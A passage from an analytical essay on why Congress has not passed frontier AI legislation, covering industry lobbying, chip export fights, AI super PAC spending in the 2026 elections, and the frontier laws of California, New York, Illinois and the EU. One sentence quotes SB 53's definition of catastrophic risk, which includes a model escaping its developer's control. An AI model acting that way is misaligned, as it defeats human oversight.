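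Anthropic wants Congress to require frontier developers to publish their safety plans and test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in June 2025 as too blunt, but he said that a federal transparency standard could override state laws. So Anthropic also accepts preemption, but it wants more federal regulation in return.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of stirring up fear so that regulation would hold back its competitors. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, the conservative columnist Carney (2026) complains more broadly that big business originated the proposed rules and so has no need to capture them. There are good precedents for this suspicion in other industries. It is a better argument against licensing, which could keep a new company out of the market for months, than against a disclosure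 law that exempts small developers. Anthropic could still gain from such a law, because it already publishes most of what the law would require.

Microsoft endorsed licensing in 2023 and two years later was among the companies that most wanted the moratorium. Nvidia sells chips to every developer and has little direct interest in safety rules for models. Its main concern in Washington is whether it can sell to China, although its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

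Most of the businesses that lobby on AI don't develop frontier models. Of the 1,024 clients that Tanglis and O'Grady found in 2025, only about 200 were software and services companies. Banks, hospitals, insurers and employers use AI to sort applications or set prices, and they worry about state laws on "automated decision systems." The Chamber of Commerce, which represents many of them, supported the moratorium. A law that covered only frontier developers would cost these businesses almost nothing, and they might benefit if it forced developers to reveal known faults. They have still helped to block narrower AI proposals because they are reluctant to support a bill that doesn't preempt the state laws that affect them.

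### Chip exports and the GAIN AI Act

The companies split most openly over exports of AI chips. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, because training frontier models requires large numbers of them. The restrictions are regulations, so a president can loosen them without congressional approval.

Nvidia argues that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, giving Huawei the money and customers to catch up. Supporters of the export limits reply that China can't yet make enough good chips and that every chip Nvidia sells there eases the shortage. Both sides could be right, since the limits may slow China's developers now and speed up its chipmakers later. Nvidia also has a large financial stake in the outcome. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the company's lost sales from the restrictions at an estimated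 $50 billion.

In 2025 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill that October. Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, and Amazon reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. All three buy large numbers of AI chips and would have gotten priority over Chinese customers.

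Nvidia said the bill addressed a shortage that did not exist. The company raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025, and Huang met Trump several times during the year. Sacks also opposed the bill. In December congressional leaders left the measure out of the final defense bill, and within days Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best.

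Nvidia prevailed on the GAIN AI Act even though Microsoft and Amazon, on the other side, each spend more on lobbying than it visibly does. Huang's access to the president probably mattered more than Nvidia's spending. The act's opponents also had the easier task, because they needed only to keep a disputed clause out of a bill whose managers wanted to avoid controversy.

### The 2026 defense bill

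In July 2026, the Senate version of the annual defense bill included the AI Overwatch Act, which would limit chip exports to China and was championed by Senator Jim Banks. The House version had no such limits. Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded an assurance from Trump that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not take part in his negotiations with China.

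The federal government then investigated the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Congressional hearings examined Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a data center operator in Singapore. Nvidia says it has always followed the export rules and has found no diverted chips. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls, the first policy response to the scandal (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

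By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the defense package. They then needed only the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He gave it on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and require the Commerce Department to send some export licenses to Congress for review. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a built-in way to detect diversion. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and press Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. These descriptions come partly from the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美国加强芯片出口管制 Nvidia面临新挑战* (2026). Negotiators included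 language from all three bills in the annual defense bill, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8, and both chambers still had to vote on it as of December 9.

If the package passes, Congress will have overridden the stated interests of Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, on a technical subject. Nvidia's lobbying operation was larger in 2026 than in 2025, so a lack of money can't explain its defeat. An investigation had made its position embarrassing to defend, and members of both parties already wanted to be tough on China. Other large technology companies had backed limits the year before, which made it hard to claim that such rules would wreck the American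 industry.

The defense bill also shows that Congress can use must-pass bills to restrict private companies, not just the government's own conduct, when the subject is national security and the responsible committee chairs agree. Proposals for a frontier model safety law have so far met neither condition.

### Leading the Future, Meta and Public First

AI investors copied the crypto industry's strategy of supporting friendly candidates in both parties and opposing a few critics to deter others. Campaign Legal Center calculated in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups by late September. That total includes donations from both sides of the argument over regulation.

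Leading the Future, the biggest network, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and preemption of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The network backs Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

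The group announced in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee's own filings showed smaller totals. It had raised more than $50 million by the end of 2025, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and another $25 million in the next three months, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Pledges and money given directly to affiliates may account for the difference.

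Meta set up its own committees and put about $65 million into them, mainly for state elections. By June 22, the committees had spent only $1.9 million on the races covered by *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker.

On the other side, Public First supports stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. This condition may matter less than it appears, since a group that gets $20 million for its other work can raise its election money from someone else. Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First.

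By late June the two camps had spent similar amounts. Fortune (2026) put the pro-industry groups at $22 million and the pro-safety groups at nearly $28 million, while the anonymous tracker put Leading the Future at $26.3 million and Public First at $18.9 million. The totals depend on which smaller groups are counted on each side. Either way, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong to tell POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation," though his description fits lobbying in Washington much better than it fits elections.

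### Alex Bores and the New York primary

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the June primary would decide it.

The network spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge, using federal records, puts the two networks' combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That was more than 40 percent of their primary spending nationwide.

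Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress, and other candidates will have noticed. But the side backing Bores had spent more and still lost. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's next representative will probably vote for regulation anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

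The contest may also have hurt the industry by making AI money a campaign issue. Sledge argues that the contest pushed the super PACs into a less public role. They spent far less in the general election than in the primaries, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

### AI money in the November results

Technology super PACs spent $250 million on the midterms, according to a widely repeated figure from Molly White, a writer who tracks these groups. That total combines crypto and AI spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million to crypto. The AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan, who used White's data.

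Crypto groups also account for most of the widely quoted losses. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto or AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, and that $74.7 million had gone to the losing side. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million in Ohio alone, where Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat. The AI spending White lists for the nine defeats totals only about $7 million, including some money from the primaries.

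The AI industry's largest loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures the same day, so the nickname was probably an effective attack.

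In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, and he lost to Manny Rutinel. It also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who won his nomination but lost in November. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Democrats took control of Congress, and a bad year for Republicans explains those results at least as well as opinions about AI do.

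Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. A donor can't change the result in such a seat but can earn the winner's gratitude, and the wins improve the group's record. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92 percent of its races, but *Election results* on White's website found that it did so in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White calls a race competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning to one party.

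A seat that is safe in November can still have a close primary. In April, Leading the Future promised $1.5 million to three candidates who faced primary opponents in reliably Republican districts, according to Fox News. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries. A tally of competitive general elections leaves out spending in primaries for safe seats, which can affect who sits in Congress for decades.

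The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described its aim in similar terms in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), saying it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." By that standard it had a reasonable year, since most of its candidates will take office. Public First overstated the November results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," because some of its own candidates lost and the industry risked little in the close races. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

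Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. Its bigger problem is that it relies on politicians fearing it, and they now have less reason to. The crypto industry could claim credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024, but the AI industry can point only to the defeat of Alex Bores, and a Democrat with similar views took the seat he sought.

### Research on whether lobbying works

The best-known large study of lobbying in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They identified 98 issues by asking a random sample of registered lobbyists what each had most recently worked on. Many earlier studies had looked at famous fights, in which lobbying is unusually intense. Baumgartner's team interviewed more than 300 people on all sides of the 98 issues and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

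The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other side. Lobbying budgets, campaign donations and the number of well-connected lobbyists were all weakly related to the outcome. The best predictor was which side wanted to keep things as they were. On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed after four years.

Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless. Rich groups often won the earlier fights that shaped existing policy, so they start with an advantage. Wealthy groups also tend to be on both sides of an issue, as Nvidia and Microsoft were over chips, so their advantages partly cancel out. And the sample consisted of issues that lobbyists were working on, so it probably missed issues where an industry is so strong that nobody challenges it.

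These findings fit AI fairly well. The moratorium's backers had more money but lost when they tried to change existing policy. So did the supporters of the GAIN AI Act in 2025, including Microsoft and Amazon. Supporters of a federal safety law also have to change existing policy, and they have less money than either group. Even without industry opposition, a new law within four years of Altman's 2023 testimony would have been somewhat unusual.

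The study's findings apply less well today because it ended before the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which opened the way to super PACs. A lobbyist in 2000 could offer a campaign donation of a few thousand dollars but could not credibly threaten to have a super PAC spend $10 million supporting a member's opponent. That threat may be more effective than the ordinary lobbying Baumgartner's team measured. But it can't explain why Congress failed to pass a law regulating frontier AI in 2023 or 2024, because Leading the Future didn't exist yet.

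There is less research on AI specifically. For a 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that makes policy serve companies at the public's expense. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence on academic research, often through funding, and nine mentioned its control over information that officials need.

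The interviews collected opinions, so they can't show how often any of this changes a law. They do suggest that lobbying reports may miss some of the industry's influence. A company may influence a bill without reporting any lobbying spending when a senator invites its executives to explain AI, or when an aide relies on its account of what safety tests can detect.

### How much of the inaction lobbying explains

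Lobbying reports do not have to show which side a client took. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls but wanted opposite things, so their combined budgets do not measure the pressure on Congress in either direction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia increased their budgets in the summer of 2026, when both parties were becoming more critical of AI, so some of the spending may have been a response to the prospect of a law.

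Spending is also a poor guide to how hard a company could lobby. Nvidia's $4.9 million was about one ten-thousandth of the $50 billion in sales it reportedly lost, so it could have spent far more if money alone could buy the policy it wanted. Above a certain level, another lobbyist probably adds little. Access to the president or a committee chair is worth more but doesn't appear in the spending totals.

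Nvidia's failure to keep chip limits out of the 2026 defense bill, like the two defeats on preemption, is evidence against lobbying as the main explanation. When companies did succeed, as with the GAIN AI Act, they were usually defending existing policy with help from someone who could already block a bill.

But companies that oppose a frontier safety law are defending existing policy too, and leaders such as Mike Johnson agree with them. Lobbying probably makes such leaders more confident and gives them arguments. It may also have discouraged some members from writing a strict bill.

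Measuring that last effect would require knowing what members would have proposed without the industry's money. Staff who abandoned a proposal because they feared a super PAC could provide good evidence in interviews. Congress does not publish its early drafts or a list of lobbyists' meetings with members, so most of this evidence is private.

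## State legislatures that passed frontier AI laws, and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, and the European Union has added rules for these models to its AI Act, despite lobbying by the same companies that lobby Congress about AI. In each place the final rules were weaker than an earlier version, and California needed two attempts to get a law.

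### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist."

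The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol that described its tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on infrastructure, and crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

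The bill also covered companies that rented out large computing clusters, which would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the compute threshold.

Developers objected most to the liability provisions. The attorney general could have sued for damages and, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that only just fell under the bill, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than making them pay for every harm, and a court would have compared their precautions with those of similar companies. Wiener had already softened this standard from the June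 version, which required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.

Meta and other companies that let anyone download their models were worried because the bill held the original developer responsible for some modified copies, which the developer could no longer control. The section listing those copies seems to contain a mistake. The June version covered any copy that someone had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, with less than a set amount of computation. The final version covered such copies only if the extra training cost more than $10 million, which excludes nearly all of them. Someone probably made this mistake while adding a cost test to several clauses at once. A technical adviser might have caught it before the bill passed.

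### The lobbying and the veto

The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes a letter in which Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter with the investment firm Y Combinator saying the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." OpenAI and Meta also opposed the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that all the major AI companies were either lobbying against it or belonged to trade groups that were, though members do not necessarily share their trade group's position.

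Anthropic moved away from its trade group's position. After Wiener amended the bill in response to the company's criticisms, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," Pluribus News reported. Elon Musk, who owns a rival developer, also gave the bill lukewarm support. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, written by supporters of the bill, lists among its backers more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and over 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood.

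AI researchers were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, supported it. Fortune (2024) listed Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, among the opponents. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, as she had opposed the federal privacy bill two years earlier. Newsom could therefore cite eminent scientists and senior Democrats in support of either decision.

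Despite this opposition, the state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed it on August 28 with 48 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The companies then had only Governor Newsom left to persuade, and he vetoed the bill on September 29.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he thought a state law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a company was using a model for something risky and was not based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

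The first two objections can't have been decisive, because the law Newsom signed a year later has the same compute threshold and also takes no account of how a model is used. The difference was how much the bill and the later law demanded of developers. Two weeks before the veto, Newsom told a technology conference that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect," and he began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He may have been responding to lobbyists or protecting his state's most valuable industry, motives that a governor of California would find hard to separate.

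### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. Li co-led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a Berkeley computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had opposed SB 1047, which made it harder for the industry to dismiss the group as alarmist.

The group published its report in June 2025. It endorsed no bill but recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and the results of their pre-release tests, that they report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also found "growing evidence" for some of the risks that had motivated SB 1047, including AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as quoted in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025).

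Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, about three months after the veto. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May, but that vote is little evidence of support for regulating developers, because the bill did not yet include the disclosure duties. The Assembly added those later, in amendments that drew on the experts' report. It passed the amended bill on September 12 with 59 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*.

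SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits, the checks on computing customers, the Board of Frontier Models and the ban on releasing dangerous models. It also gave the attorney general no special power to seek damages. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

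When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. Every three months or so, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, which the public may never see. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. If an employee who works on these risks warns the authorities about a catastrophic danger, the developer can't punish them for it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

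SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules for frontier developers on catastrophic risk. The industry wants Congress to preempt state laws in much the same way.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. OpenAI, which did not endorse it, had asked Newsom in August to let companies satisfy state rules by following European or federal ones. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups still opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a group funded by technology companies, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague. It also criticized a $100 million cost threshold, which was not in the final text.

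Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a response to the experts' report and to Congress's failure to act. He also called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### How lawmakers define a frontier model

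A law on frontier models has to identify them, preferably before anyone builds them. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is at that stage, but its developer knows roughly how much computation it plans to use, and a regulator can check that figure against the developer's chips and electricity bills.

A language model contains a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model over text that software has divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

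training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This model would be well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations but below California's 10^26. Meta's largest Llama model of 2024 was about this size. A developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to exceed California's threshold with the same number of parameters. SB 53 also counts later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its first version is finished.

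California took its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report models above that threshold to the federal government. No experiment shows that models become dangerous at that point. The number mainly separated the next generation of models from those already on the market.

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. That is roughly a sixth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V3 does better on most tests. Developers can also train a small model on a larger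 one's answers, a method called distillation, or get better results by letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it. The thresholds do not include computation at that stage.

As chips get cheaper, companies well behind the frontier eventually cross any fixed computation threshold. To avoid regulating them, SB 1047 also required that a model cost more than $100 million to train. This test partly adjusts for cheaper chips, since $100 million buys more computation each year. SB 53 instead applies its main duties only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A revenue test is easy to check and protects small firms, but it means that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would not need a safety framework. The laboratory would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts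 about its models.

The alternative is to let an agency change the threshold. SB 1047 would have allowed an agency to change the compute threshold but not the cost test. Under SB 53, California's technology department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold itself and can also apply the rules to a model that falls below it. Letting an agency change the threshold is the best way to keep it from going out of date, but legislators must trust the agency to decide which companies the law covers.

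### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the New York bill. An AI super PAC later helped defeat Bores when he ran for Congress.

The bill kept much of SB 1047. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual outside audits and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model.

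New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes the result as a compromise between pressure from the technology industry and sponsors who wanted a stricter law.

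The amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced most of the act with California's text. They removed the release ban, the audits, the distillation clause and the act's own whistleblower protections, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Large developers must tell regulators who owns them in order to operate a frontier model in the state, and they must pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' cybersecurity. That office can write further rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York, unlike California, could tighten its law without another vote in the legislature. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

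### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois restored one of the provisions that New York had dropped. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions as SB 53 but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted safety documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

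TechNet told legislators that the Illinois bill would require auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" because no national standards exist. But Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could create "a de facto national direction of travel" by aligning their laws. OpenAI preferred a federal law but wanted any state laws to use the same text.

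The bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
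|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
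| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### How the European Union added general-purpose models to its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It called for a ban on a few uses, such as scoring citizens' social behavior, and strict rules for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single use.

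EU lawmakers began to address the gap in 2022. The task became urgent when ChatGPT was released that November, because an AI law that did not cover the best-known AI product would have looked absurd. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on companies that develop "foundation models," its term for large models that other products build on.

Companies lobbied throughout. Time magazine later reported that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk. After the Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the rules would damage Europe's competitiveness.

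The most serious challenge to the EU's rules for foundation models came from national governments. In November 2023, during negotiations over the final text of the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris startup advised by Cédric O, a former French digital minister who also held shares in it. Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. Both governments argued that Europe should regulate uses of AI and avoid burdening the few European companies that could compete with American ones.

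Under EU voting rules, blocking a law takes at least four governments representing more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have almost half the population but were one country short. They would probably have found a fourth if the talks had gone badly enough, so the negotiators had to make concessions to them.

The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties but spared smaller developers the heaviest ones. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk." The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Companies can use a voluntary code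 of practice to show that they comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed some of the legislators who had heard the company described as Europe's independent champion.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine their developers was due to start a year later. The code of practice came out in July 2025, more than two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, but Meta refused.

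The original part of the AI Act has had more trouble than the rules lawmakers added midway, which took effect first. Its strict rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies asked for a pause, and the Trump administration attacked EU technology rules in general. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 the Parliament and member governments agreed to move the main date to December 2027.

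### Why these legislatures acted when Congress did not

Democrats hold the governor's office and both chambers in California, New York and Illinois. This surely helped, because no hostile Speaker could keep a bill off the floor. But one-party control did not save SB 1047, and most other states that Democrats control have no frontier AI law. Democrats in Congress also stopped their own privacy bill in 2022, when they controlled both chambers. One-party control is not necessary either, since the European Union's law had to satisfy governments and legislators from across the political spectrum.

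None of the three states has a filibuster like the U.S. Senate's, but these bills would have passed even under a 60 percent rule. In California's 80-member Assembly, 59 members voted for SB 53 and 48, exactly 60 percent, voted for SB 1047. The filibuster matters more in Congress because neither party's majority there is nearly as large as the Democrats' in California.

Deadlines probably did more to get these bills passed. SB 1047 cleared the California legislature two days before its session ended, and SB 53 passed the Assembly on the last scheduled day of the 2025 session. Illinois legislators approved SB 315 on May 29, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, two days before their deadline. European negotiators wanted a deal in time for final votes before the June 2024 elections. A deadline forces people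 who are close to agreement to settle the last details. It doesn't help a bill that legislative leaders don't want, and members of Congress face little embarrassment when bills expire at the end of each two-year term.

The laws also had persistent sponsors. Wiener introduced a new bill within months of a veto, and the RAISE Act's sponsors accepted a much weaker law rather than none. But Congress also has persistent sponsors, such as Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who have been proposing AI bills together since 2023.

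Governors and the president made a larger difference. Newsom and Hochul each rejected a strict bill, but both wanted some kind of law and made clear what they would sign, so Wiener and Bores could write to those terms. President Trump, who considers himself a sufficient guardrail, has given Congress no such terms. His opposition has also reached state legislatures. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a transparency bill for frontier developers. Utah has one-party control, no filibuster and a short session, but the bill did not pass after the White House told the state's senators that it opposed it.

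A model statute did not persuade Congress to pass a privacy law, but one clearly helped New York and Illinois to regulate frontier AI. Both states copied the definitions in California's SB 53 almost word for word. The first law was the hardest to pass, because companies that already had to comply with SB 53 had little reason to fight a near copy. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported Illinois's stricter version of SB 53 two years later.

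Technical knowledge mattered less than it might seem. California's legislature passed SB 1047 without the experts' report. The report mainly helped the governor, who had already decided against liability, justify a different kind of law.

### Did these laws pass because they ask so little?

Critics on both sides suspect that the state laws passed only because they are weak. According to the opening section of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Each company writes its own framework, so it can promise very little and still comply fully. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which has $500 million in revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 3 percent.

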